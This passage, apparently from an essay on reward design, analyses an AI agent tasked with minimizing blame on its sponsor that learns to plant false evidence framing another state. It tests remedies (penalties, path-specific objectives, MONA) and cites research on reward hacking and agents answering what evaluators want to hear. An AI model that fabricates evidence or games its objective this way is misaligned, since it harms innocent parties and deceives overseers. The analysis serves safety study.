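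The proof doesn't depend on the kind of evidence, so it covers fabricated alibis as well as planted trails. As long as the defender is right about how S behaves, average suspicion will not fall below the defender's prior, even if the defender is wrong about T's habits or starts with a poor estimate of *p*.

The result holds on average, and a single attack can turn out better for S. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) notes that one more observation may lower belief in the truth even though it raises that belief on average. Francetich and Kreps begin with a die that has a one in ten chance of being loaded. A loaded die shows a five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. If the die is loaded, a single throw has a four in five chance of lowering an observer's probability that it is loaded, from 0.100 to 0.096. A five raises that probability to 0.118, which brings the average just above 0.100. Similarly,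 a sponsor that frames T in 30 percent of its attacks faces a suspicion of 0.33 in those attacks and 0.64 in the rest.

### Evidence out of reach and sponsors with no need to hide

Investigators also have evidence that a forger cannot easily tamper with, such as intercepted phone calls between the people who ordered the attack. Rid and Buchanan argue that only governments have a broad enough range of sources to identify the most skilled attackers with confidence.

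The demands of an operation can also rule out suspects. Whoever made Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and probably some of the same machines to test it on, which left very few candidates. Forged code would not have incriminated a country that plainly lacked the means. A forgery may have to withstand later scrutiny, because other firms and researchers often keep analyzing an attack after a government or company publishes its findings.

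The stronger such evidence is, the more it weakens the incentive to frame another state. In the first version of the example, if an intercept were as incriminating as the traces of an open operation, the probability that S did it would be 0.89 without framing and 0.56 with it, so framing would still help a great deal. If the intercept were a thousand times as likely if S did it as if anyone else did, the probabilities would be 0.999 and 0.994, and the forgery would make little difference. Moderately good intelligence therefore doesn't remove the incentive unless it also exposes the forgery, in which case the agent has to consider the exposure threshold of about 55 percent.

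A sponsor may also have little to fear from blame. In the blame game of Edwards and colleagues, an attacker is vulnerable if blame can hurt it, perhaps because the victim could strike back or exposure would damage its diplomatic position. A victim that knows the attacker is invulnerable does best to stay silent, unless silence would hurt it more than making an accusation it cannot back up. When China stopped exporting rare earths to press Japan to release a fishing boat captain, Japan did not directly accuse China. An invulnerable attacker therefore has no need of a third state to take the blame.

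Where the victim is likely to stay silent, framing could even make matters worse for the sponsor. A victim that would have ignored an unclear incident might feel obliged to act once it had clear evidence against a country it could punish, and its investigation might lead back to S. The blame game cannot show how often this would happen, because the attacker in it cannot plant evidence. Edwards and colleagues exclude what they call false flag incidents, but they use the term for cases in which the victim blames a country it knows is innocent. They also consider an attack by an outsider that leads the victim to blame the wrong country. If that country then has reason to attack the victim in return, the mistake can end the peace between them.

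Some sponsors want the victim to know who they are. Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, distinguish hiding an operation while it is under way from hiding who was behind it afterwards. A state that steals secrets does not need the victim to do anything, so it gains little by claiming credit and may lose its access. A state that wants to coerce the victim benefits from being identified, because its threats of future attacks are more credible if the victim knows it carried out the last one. It can claim credit publicly or tell only the victim, who can then give in without public pressure to retaliate.

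Framing T would ruin an operation meant to demonstrate S's capability, because the victim would credit T instead. But a sponsor that wanted full public credit would be unlikely to tell its agent to minimize blame. That instruction is more likely to come from a state that is spying, or from one that wants to deny the attack in public and acknowledge it in private. In the second case, the sponsor would have to tell the agent about the exception. Poznansky and Perkoski also expect states to claim attacks less often than political hacking groups do, since states are easier to retaliate against. The objection therefore excludes some sponsors, but the argument still applies to many others.

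### Why an agent might frame T anyway

Mathematically, framing cannot push average suspicion of S below its prior when the defender knows S's strategy, but S may still have reason to frame T. In the equilibrium of the second version, it does so in 60 percent of its attacks. S would be worse off if it stopped and the defender learned of the change, because suspicion of S after every clean operation would then be 0.71 instead of 0.50.

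Each time S frames T, suspicion of T rises from 0.30 to 0.50. In S's other attacks the lack of marks clears T completely, so the average suspicion of T over all of S's attacks is still 0.30. That average would do little to protect T if the defender imposed sanctions or struck back after one of the framed attacks, since clearing T of the next attack would not undo the damage.

The defender also loses when T really is guilty, because T's marks now establish its guilt with a probability of only 0.50. They would have been conclusive if S never framed anyone. Baliga and colleagues see a similar problem with attacks that appear to come from China. Other attackers have a reason to operate through Chinese computers, which makes it easier for Chinese attackers to deny responsibility. In their view, this may also help explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for such attacks.

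In one of their invented examples, Iran faces two potential attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israel's attacks. Israel takes 80 percent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes half. Iran then improves its detection and notices every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. It can no longer be sure enough about either country, so it stops retaliating, and both attack whenever they can. Nobody forges anything in this example, but planted evidence that made Israeli attacks look Saudi could have the same effect. In *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (Kellogg Insight, 2018), Baliga said that a defender with noisy evidence might want to hold back, because others could exploit an aggressive policy. A careful defender may thus avoid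 punishing the wrong country but end up punishing nobody, which would suit a sponsor that mainly wants to escape retaliation.

The bound also depends on what the defender knows, which the agent can only estimate. In the second version, the agent's best choice is to frame T whenever it thinks the defender expects framing in fewer than 60 percent of S's attacks. Suppose it thinks the figure is 20 percent. It predicts that T's marks will leave S at 0.25 and goes ahead. If the defender in fact expects S to frame T every time, S ends up at 0.625 and T rises from its prior of 0.30 to 0.375. The agent has made its sponsor look worse and damaged T's reputation without any benefit to S.

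An agent could easily make this mistake if it had learned about investigators from old cases and they had since become more wary. It could also make the opposite mistake, overestimating the defender and running clean operations as a result. In either case, the equilibrium is a poor guide to a first encounter. A defender that has never dealt with this agent has no record of how often it frames others. The likelihood ratio of 10 in the first version is roughly what the defender would use if it expected S to plant T's marks in one attack out of ten, which may be a reasonable guess early on.

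Finally, a sponsor may care less about being suspected than about being publicly named. Suppose the defender names S when its suspicion of S passes 0.60. In the first version of the example, this cutoff gave the agent no reason to frame anyone, because a clean operation left suspicion of S at 0.50. In the second version, the lack of marks counts in T's favor, so if S is known to run only clean operations, suspicion of S reaches 0.71 and the defender names it every time. If S instead frames T in between 40 and 90 percent of its attacks, suspicion of S stays below 0.60 whether or not marks appear, so the defender never names S even though it knows exactly how often S plants evidence.

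With a cutoff of 0.40, the defender would name S on its prior alone. But if S could limit itself to framing T in just under 40 percent of its attacks, and the defender knew this, T's marks would leave suspicion of S just under the cutoff. S would then escape accusation in nearly four attacks out of ten, even though average suspicion of S would be about 0.52, slightly above the prior, as the bound requires. The difficulty is keeping to that limit, because in any one attack the agent would do better to frame T. If the defender expected it to frame T every time, T's marks would no longer protect S.

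A government that publicly names a culprit must also convince people who cannot see its secret evidence. Edwards and colleagues recount that after the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, outside experts doubted the claim until the FBI and others produced more evidence. According to The Cipher Brief, a security news site, those who carry out false flags may be trying to weaken public confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond, without expecting to fool intelligence services. Rid and Buchanan warn that political decisions may outpace an investigation, which can also help the attacker. An agent scored on public accusations could therefore gain from a forgery that the defender's own analysts never believed.

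## The case for rewriting the objective

An agent that frames T is doing what its instruction rewards, so the sponsor might prevent the framing by writing a better one. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) suggests breaking an aim into more concrete parts when it has no measurable proxy.

The sponsor in the example could try at least five formulations of the objective. Most of the research cited below deals with other problems, such as recommending content, so applying it to a framed state extends it beyond what was studied. The figures for S, T and O are new calculations on the same invented example. Unless stated otherwise, planted evidence is ten times as probable if the framed party is responsible as if anyone else is.

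### Protecting T by name

The smallest change is to add "do not frame T" to the original instruction. The agent then frames O, which leaves suspicion of S at 0.18, still far better for the sponsor than a clean operation. Suspicion of O rises by 0.51, as much as suspicion of T would have risen, so the exception moves the harm to O without reducing it.

If O consisted of four states and the sponsor lengthened the list to protect T and three of them, the agent could still bring S down to 0.34 by framing the fourth. Even a complete list wouldn't rule out a fabricated alibi, since an alibi incriminates no particular state. The agent could therefore follow the instruction exactly and still make T the leading suspect.

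In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this kind of repair "patching", in which someone notices bad behavior and changes the reward to stop encouraging it. They point out that patching works only if whoever sets the reward can detect the behavior. A sponsor that had never thought of a fabricated alibi would not know to forbid one.

### Letting nobody be named

To protect every innocent country, the sponsor could tell the agent to minimize the chance that the defender names anyone. Suppose the defender names a suspect once its suspicion passes 0.60. It would name S after an open operation, T after the agent frames T, and O after the agent frames O. After a clean operation, S is the leading suspect at only 0.50, so the defender names nobody.

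Some forgeries do as well as the clean operation if they succeed. A fabricated alibi leaves T with the highest probability, at 0.55, and a faint trail to T, with a likelihood ratio below 3.5, also keeps everyone under 0.60. But a defender who exposed the forgery would name S, so the agent chooses the clean operation.

That result depends on the sponsor starting below the cutoff. If the priors are instead 0.70 for S, 0.20 for T and 0.10 for O, a clean operation leads the defender to name S. The agent can avoid this by planting evidence that is three times as probable if T did it as if S or O did. Multiplying the priors by these relative likelihoods gives 0.70, 0.60 and 0.10. Dividing by their sum, 1.40, gives suspicions of 0.50 for S, 0.43 for T and 0.07 for O, so the defender names nobody. The same happens for any ratio between about 1.8 and 6. A ratio of 10 would raise T to 0.71, past the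 cutoff, so the agent has a reason to make its forgery only moderately convincing.

T escapes a public accusation, but the defender now suspects it more than twice as much as before. A government can act on suspicions it never announces. The agent would also accept almost any risk of exposure, because a clean operation is certain to end in an accusation.

An alert defender causes similar trouble even with the original priors. In the second version of the example, where the defender knows how often S plants T's marks, the defender names a sponsor that runs only clean operations. To keep every suspect below the 0.60 cutoff, S must frame T in 40 to 73 percent of its attacks. Below that range, either S or T passes the cutoff, and above it, O does whenever an attack leaves no marks.

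### Keeping the defender uncertain

The sponsor could drop the cutoff and ask for as much doubt as possible. The usual measure of doubt is Shannon entropy, which is the negative sum of each suspect's probability times its natural logarithm, expressed in nats. With three suspects, entropy is zero when the defender is certain and reaches its maximum of 1.10 nats when the defender assigns each suspect a probability of one third.

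Framing T leaves an entropy of only 0.60, compared with 1.03 for a clean operation, so the agent no longer has a reason to frame T. But it can raise entropy above 1.03 by spreading suspicion evenly. It would plant weak evidence against both innocent parties, 1.67 times as probable under T as under S and 2.5 times as probable under O as under S. This would put all three parties at 0.33. Suspicion of T would hardly change. O, the least suspected party, would see the largest increase, from 0.20, because it starts furthest below an even share.

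The result also depends on how the sponsor counts suspects. If the agent treats O as four separate states with a prior of 0.05 each, an even share among the six suspects is 0.17. Suspicion of each of the four then more than triples, and suspicion of T falls from 0.30 to 0.17.

The sponsor, S, may even harm itself with this instruction. If the defender's prior for S is only 0.05, an agent that spreads suspicion evenly among the three suspects to make the case harder to solve raises S's probability to 0.33.

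### Leaving the defender's beliefs where they were

After a clean operation, the defender believes exactly what it believed before the forensic work. The sponsor could make that the goal and penalize the agent for any change in the defender's beliefs. A standard measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With *p* for a suspect's probability before the evidence and *q* for its probability afterwards, one calculates *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) for each suspect and adds up the results. The total is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. For framing T it is

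0.135 × ln(0.135/0.50) + 0.811 × ln(0.811/0.30) + 0.054 × ln(0.054/0.20) = 0.56 nats

| Plan | Suspicion of S | Suspicion of T | Suspicion of O | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open operation | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Clean operation | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Framing T | 0.135 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Framing O | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
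| Fabricated alibi | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Even spread | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.07 |

An agent that minimizes the last column runs a clean operation, because that scores zero and no plan can score lower. Even an open operation scores better than framing T. The sponsor doesn't need to list innocent countries or guess when the defender makes accusations.

The objective can reward planting false evidence when the agent cannot remove every trace. Suppose some code has to stay on the victim's machines, and finding it is four times as probable if S is responsible as if T or O is. Suspicion becomes 0.80 for S, 0.12 for T and 0.08 for O, a divergence of 0.19. The agent can return the divergence to zero by planting evidence that is four times as probable if T or O did it as if S did, which restores the prior of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Planting equally strong evidence against T alone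 would reduce the divergence to 0.08. In both cases, the agent improves its score by undoing the defender's progress toward the right answer. The sponsor could instead measure change from the beliefs the defender would reach after finding the unavoidable traces, but choosing such a baseline has its own difficulties.

The defender's beliefs are also hard to observe. Developers have trained AI systems with rewards that depend on another party's beliefs, but in settings where they could check those beliefs. *Playing Along* (2026) describes using 225 scenarios to train a language model to protect secrets from an attacker in conversation. The model earns a reward of 1 if the attacker finishes confident of success but holding a false belief, and nothing if the attacker has gained any new piece of the truth. Calculating that reward required knowing what the attacker believed. A sponsor would seldom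 have that kind of access to the beliefs of a foreign intelligence service.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* suggests replacing a proxy that nobody can observe when it is needed with something observable earlier in the causal chain. Here that would be the evidence the operation leaves behind. An objective that accounts for how the evidence got there could treat erasing a trace differently from planting one, which none of the calculations based on beliefs can do.

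### Scoring the plan as if planted evidence had no effect

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, considered a system that chooses social media posts to attract clicks. The system may benefit from changing users' opinions, for example because emotional users' clicks are easier to predict. They proposed rewarding it instead for the clicks a model predicts from users' original opinions. The system could still change people's opinions but would gain nothing by it.

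*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this into a general method. The designer first identifies any "delicate" part of the world, one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The designer then scores each action as if the delicate part had the value it would have had under some default action, while everything else responds normally. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes the agent's task as imagining that it cannot influence the delicate part.

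In the blame example, the agent's plan affects its score along two paths:

- plan → sponsor's own traces → defender's suspicion of S → score
- plan → planted items → defender's suspicion of S → score

Together these form a causal influence diagram, which shows causes and effects and marks which variables are decisions and which are scores. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the agent follows its best plan, but one variable, *X*, is given the value it would have had under a different plan. If the effects of this change alter the expected score, and the same is true for every other equally good plan, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X*. Loosely, influencing *X* is part of how the agent earns its score.

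Under the original instruction, the best plan is to erase the sponsor's traces and frame T, which leaves S at 0.135. If there were no planted items, as in a clean operation, S would be 0.50. If the sponsor's traces were instead as they are in an open operation, S would be 0.56. Either change would affect the score, so the agent has an incentive to control both the planted items and the traces.

We can also test for an instrumental control incentive without numbers. A diagram allows one on *X* exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the score. In the blame example, a path-specific objective would set the planted items to "none" when scoring, whatever the agent actually plants. This cuts the arrow from the plan to the planted items, so the agent has no incentive to control them. The arrow from the plan to the sponsor's own traces remains, so the agent still has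 an incentive to erase them.

| Plan | Actual suspicion of S | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Open operation | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Framing T, sponsor's traces left in place | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Clean operation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Framing T, sponsor's traces removed | 0.135 | 0.50 |

Lower scores are better, so the agent improves its score by removing the sponsor's traces. Planting evidence doesn't change the score, and neither would fabricating an alibi, provided the designer counts the alibi as a planted item.

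The designer has to choose which influences to cut from the agent's objective. Treating the defender's suspicion itself as the delicate variable would give every plan the same score, and the agent would have no reason to hide. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) makes a similarly broad cut in a small war game where one player can mislead another. Training removes the first player's influence on the second player's decision. The first player is then rewarded only for what it gets directly from its own move, so it learns the honest policy. A sponsor that wants secrecy cannot cut that much, because erasing traces also works by influencing the defender.

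### Framing without a reason to frame

The clean operation and the plan that frames T have the same path-specific score, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The defender exposing the forgery would not change this, because any resulting harm to S would also come from the planted items. A small disadvantage, such as the time a forgery takes, would make the agent choose the clean operation. But if a false trail kept investigators busy while the agent finished its mission, the agent would plant one for that purpose, and the designer would have to cut another path, from planted items through the mission's success to the score.

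Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method on a simulated agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent scored as if the person never moved takes the long way. When the researchers gave this second agent a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took advantage of the clear path, for an average reward of 1.43.

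For this reason, the method is safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that nobody is likely to harm it without trying to. The researchers also simulated content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. Some drift remained because users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations had this effect.

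Attribution may not be very reliable either. The Pentagon mistakenly blamed Iraq in 1998 even though nobody had forged evidence. An agent that is indifferent to where its operation seems to come from could cause many such mistakes.

### Separating planted items from real traces

A path-specific objective requires a causal model that distinguishes the sponsor's own traces from the items the agent planted, but some evidence belongs to both categories. If an agent uses tools that investigators associate with T, or works during T's office hours, it leaves real traces of the operation that also point to T.

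Suppose the model counts a borrowed tool as one of the sponsor's own traces, and the defender thinks that tool is three times as likely to appear if T attacked as if S or O did. The agent's score then improves from 0.50 to 0.31, and suspicion of T rises to 0.56. If the tool is ten times as likely under T, the score returns to 0.135 and the remedy has achieved nothing. The agent would therefore look for ways to incriminate T that the model does not count as planting. Baliga and colleagues' example of Russian hackers who used Iranian tools shows that attackers already have such methods.

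Even clear categories may not be enough if two variables tend to change together. Carey, Langlois and colleagues warned that removing an incentive means little when one variable can act as a proxy for another. Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, illustrate this with a mobile game that picks new players' opponents to sell weapons. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive mace overrates the mace and also starts learning how to use one. The designer has the system predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the mace had not changed. But opinion and skill always change together in the system's data, so the data cannot show which one leads to purchases. If the system attributes purchases to skill, it will keep promoting the mace.

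An agent could make the same mistake if it learned from past operations in which framing always came with unusually thorough removal of traces. It might attribute the whole drop from 0.50 to 0.135 to the removal and keep favoring plans of that type, including the forgery.

One of the *Agent Incentives* researchers replied to Armstrong and Gorman that an agent with no control incentive on a variable can still change it as a side effect. The team had added "instrumental" to the term "control incentive" to make that clear. Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because an agent can learn to act as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

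The path-specific score can also be hard to measure. For a plan that frames T, it is the suspicion the defender would have reached if the same operation had gone ahead without the planted items. This is easy to calculate in the example because the rest of the plan is identical to a clean operation. In a long operation, however, an early false trail could change where investigators look and therefore which of the sponsor's traces they find later. According to Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, experiments cannot identify path-specific effects that extend beyond one time step. The designer needs a simulation or additional assumptions about how the world works.

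Carey adds that AI systems do not always have a causal model of their environment, and that when they do, it may be spread across millions of internal weights that are hard to interpret. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) tries to make the model explicit by having language-model agents write out a causal influence diagram before they act and revise it as they go, so that others can check it. This would help a sponsor see how the agent classed each item. But the agent would be drawing the diagram that determines its own score, and it would score higher by classing a borrowed tool as an ordinary trace.

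The sponsor could instead ask the agent which items it had planted. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies questions like this, where the AI knows something that its questioners cannot observe. It proves that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. An agent can learn to give the answers that its evaluators would judge to be true. As long as the evaluators are right, an honest agent would give the same answers, so both agents would get the same feedback. Their answers may differ later, when the evaluators are mistaken. The theorem does not imply that any particular agent will lie, but a sponsor that relies on the agent's account of what it planted has no guarantee that the account is true.

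### Keeping the defender's verdict out of the reward

A sponsor could avoid sorting the evidence by training its agent without any reward that depends on what the defender concludes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues propose a method called MONA, in which an agent learns to maximize only the reward for its current step. That reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on, but not the actual later outcome.

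They apply the same test to causal diagrams to show that an agent in ordinary training has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current state and the current step's rewards, including the overseer's approval.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did much better on the withheld tests.

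In the blame example, an agent trained with MONA would gain nothing from planting a false trail that lowered suspicion of S weeks later, unless the overseer approved of planting it. That gives the sponsor a chance to refuse. But an overseer who considers the false trail a good idea will get one, and the agent still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a step is harmless. MONA does not prevent undesirable behavior that earns reward within a single step. Multi-step cheating can also return if the overseer's approval depends on outcomes, so the sponsor could not let its overseer reward whatever had escaped blame in earlier operations. The 2025 MONA paper also says the method may reduce performance, and does not recommend it for the systems of the time.

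*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) applies a related restriction to a system that only makes predictions. Training may not reward, penalize or select the predictor for any consequences of using its answers. The predictor is trained to match the probability that Bayes' rule gives for each answer, which removes the explicit reward for shading a forecast to influence events. A sponsor could still use such a predictor to estimate how the defender would react to each plan. An accurate forecast would put suspicion of S at 0.135 after the agent framed T, and an agent that used the forecast to minimize blame would still choose to frame T.

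## The case for penalizing suspicion that falls on other states

A sponsor could keep the original instruction and also penalize the agent for harming a third state. AI researchers call this a side-effect penalty, which lowers an agent's score for changes its task did not require. They developed it so that designers would not have to foresee and list every kind of damage.

An older remedy from economics is to make whoever harms outsiders pay for it afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this works only if someone can trace the harm to an actor. A successful false flag prevents that, so T cannot expect compensation from S. Any penalty for framing therefore has to be in the agent's score before it acts.

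### How the penalties work

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

task reward − λ × *d*(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is the situation against which the penalty measures a change, *d* measures the size of the change, and the weight λ sets how much it matters. (They call the weight β.)

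Their measure, relative reachability, looks at how easily the agent could still get to each possible state of its world. The reachability *R*(*x*; *y*) of state *y* from state *x* is the highest expected value of γ^*N* that the agent can achieve, where *N* is the number of steps it takes and γ is a number no larger than 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in *y* and 0 if it can never get there. With *n* possible states, the penalty is the average loss:

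*d* = (1/*n*) × [sum over all states *y* of max(*R*(baseline; *y*) − *R*(current; *y*), 0)]

Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases puts many more out of reach.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in gridworlds, which are simple simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a box stood between the agent and its goal, and the shortest route required pushing the box into a corner, where the agent could never get it out. An agent with no penalty took that route, while an agent with the relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer one that left the box where the agent could still move it.

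Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, and *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect under the *i*th function after taking action *a* in state *s*. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes any change in these amounts compared with doing nothing:

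penalty(*s*, *a*) = sum over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

The agent then maximizes its task reward minus λ × penalty / scale, where the scale is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing). The auxiliary functions do not need to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five made the agent more careful.

In a comparison of several agents across five gridworlds, the full method got the best possible outcome in all five. An ordinary agent failed in three, by wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person and disabling its own off switch. An agent with a relative reachability penalty failed in two.

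### Side effects in language-model agents

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states the world could be in, which is feasible only for very small worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers.

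*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often AI agents cause side effects by giving 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A side effect was any change the user had not authorized, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. The models caused side effects in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests accounted for much of this, because the benchmark expected models to ask a question before acting on them. When the request was clear, 4.1 percent of successful runs included a side effect.

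The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of the tasks. In a smaller test with three models, adding a confirmation policy to the prompt cut side effects by 52 to 71 percent but also lowered goal completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) collects cases in which coding agents do harm while carrying out a task. In 58 percent of them the agent acted on something outside the task's scope, and in 51 percent it deleted or overwrote data. Because the cases were chosen for harm, these figures do not measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

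*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) defines damage as an irreversible change outside the agent's scope. This includes changes that the agent's tools cannot undo, such as deletions, and acts that nobody can take back even if the tools could reverse the change. Framing T could easily be the second kind, because an agent might later delete a planted file but could not undo a retaliatory strike.

In most of these cases, an agent did something extra while trying to help. Framing is different because the agent improves its score by harming T. A measure based on unauthorized changes could also miss framing if the agent misled investigators using only permitted actions.

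### What the agent's own options leave out

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what the agent itself could still do, and framing T may not affect that. Suppose the auxiliary goals are to copy another file, keep access to the victim's network and leave without setting off an alarm. If the agent could pursue these goals equally well after framing T and after a clean operation, both plans would incur the same penalty. The agent would still choose to frame T, because that lowers suspicion of S.

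Framing T might even improve the agent's options, since investigators who follow a trail to T may leave the agent's access alone. Attainable utility preservation, unlike relative reachability, penalizes such improvements. But erasing the sponsor's traces also protects the agent's access, so the penalty would discourage that as well as framing.

The designer could add the defender's beliefs to the description of the world, so that "nobody suspects T" became a state the agent might lose the ability to reach. However, an agent that forged the evidence might still reach that state by revealing the forgery. If γ is 1, meaning the number of steps doesn't matter, relative reachability would then not penalize the agent for the suspicion. It would not intend to reveal the forgery, but the measure depends only on what the agent could do.

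These penalties can protect other people when harming them changes what the agent can achieve. Turner and colleagues' agent avoided the person in its path, presumably because bumping into the person removed them from the grid and changed the rewards available to the agent. Damaging a distant country's reputation is less likely to change the agent's options.

### Penalizing harm to others

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, contrast their approach with methods that consider only the agent's own future abilities. Their agent receives an additional reward when it finishes its task in state *s*′:

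γ × α × [sum over *V* of P(*V*) × *V*(*s*′)]

Here *V*(*s*′) is how well someone else can expect to do from that state, and P(*V*) is the probability that *V* correctly describes their prospects. The "caring coefficient" α sets how much the agent values those prospects. The agent needs a realistic estimate of what would be good or bad for the others, though it doesn't need to know who they are. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how it would get that estimate.

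In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box, and both needed the only key to the factory. With α at zero, the first agent left with the key. It scored −24, and the second agent, which could not finish, scored −123. With α between about 0.011 and 1, the first agent returned the key on its way out, which lowered its own score by one point and raised the second agent's to −33. With α above 1, the first agent let the second go first, and scored −33 while the second scored −25.

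Almost any positive coefficient prevented the worst outcome because the first agent had to give up only one point to save the second agent 90. The exchange is much less favorable in the blame example, since each point of suspicion the agent keeps off the innocent parties falls on S.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines harmful side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act. The closest match to T's situation is *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, which studies unintended changes to what others know or believe. Their 2023 paper *Epistemic Side Effects* opens with someone who sees a person pick up car keys and infers that the person is going out. They extended an existing penalty so that an agent avoids some of these effects in certain cases, and they call the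 wider problem an important challenge. Their work concerns beliefs that change as a by-product of a task, whereas the sponsor's agent earns its score by changing beliefs, so a penalty on framing has to outweigh a direct gain.

### Why a simple penalty fails

The figures from here on are new calculations on the invented example. The most obvious penalty has the agent minimize

S + λ(T + O)

where each letter stands for the defender's suspicion of that party after the investigation. Since T + O equals 1 − S, the score is also

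λ + (1 − λ)S

If λ is below 1, the score improves as suspicion of S falls, so the agent chooses framing over a clean operation, as it did with no penalty. If λ is above 1, the score improves as suspicion of S rises, so the agent leaves the sponsor's own traces in place and would gain from planting more evidence against S. Since every plan scores the same when λ is exactly 1, no value of λ makes the clean operation the single best plan.

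Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent behaves usefully. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that this can take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm. The sponsor could not avoid a similar jump with this penalty, because the agent goes straight from incriminating S to framing T as λ falls below 1.

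Squaring the suspicion that falls on each innocent party looks more promising. The agent would minimize S + λ(T² + O²), which penalizes concentrated suspicion more heavily, so one party at 0.50 adds twice the penalty of two at 0.25. Among the open operation, the clean operation and the two framing plans, the clean operation scores best for any λ between about 0.82 and 3.15. Below that range the agent frames somebody, and above it the agent leaves the sponsor's traces. If the agent can also fabricate an alibi, the range narrows to between about 1.36 and 3.15, because the alibi beats the clean operation at lower values of λ.

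Under the squared penalty, the clean operation is not the best plan for an agent with finer control over the evidence, whatever the weight λ. At λ = 1, the agent would clear S completely and split the suspicion evenly between T and O, for a score of 0.50 compared with 0.63 for the clean operation. At λ = 2, it would leave S at 0.50 but plant evidence that moves 0.05 of suspicion from T to O, because the sum of the squares is smallest when the shares are equal. Above 2, it would incriminate S.

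### Charging only for increases

The sponsor can do better by penalizing only increases in suspicion of innocent parties above the level a clean operation would leave. The agent minimizes

S + λ × [max(T − 0.30, 0) + max(O − 0.20, 0)]

Suppose a plan reduces suspicion of S by *x*, from 0.50 to 0.50 − *x*. The combined suspicion of T and O must rise by *x*, so the increases add up to at least *x*. They add up to more if one party's suspicion rises while the other's falls, because the agent gets no credit for the fall. The plan's score is therefore at least

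0.50 − *x* + λ*x* = 0.50 + (λ − 1)*x*

If λ is above 1, this is worse than the clean operation's 0.50. A plan that increases suspicion of S is also worse, because suspicion of S alone is then above 0.50. The result applies to every plan, including the alibi and the even split, so no list of forbidden methods is needed. It also does not depend on the risk of exposure, because the score cannot be below 0.50 whatever the investigators conclude.

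| Plan | Simple penalty, λ = 0.5 | Simple penalty, λ = 2 | Squared penalty, λ = 1 | Increases only, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open operation | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Clean operation | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Framing T | 0.57 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
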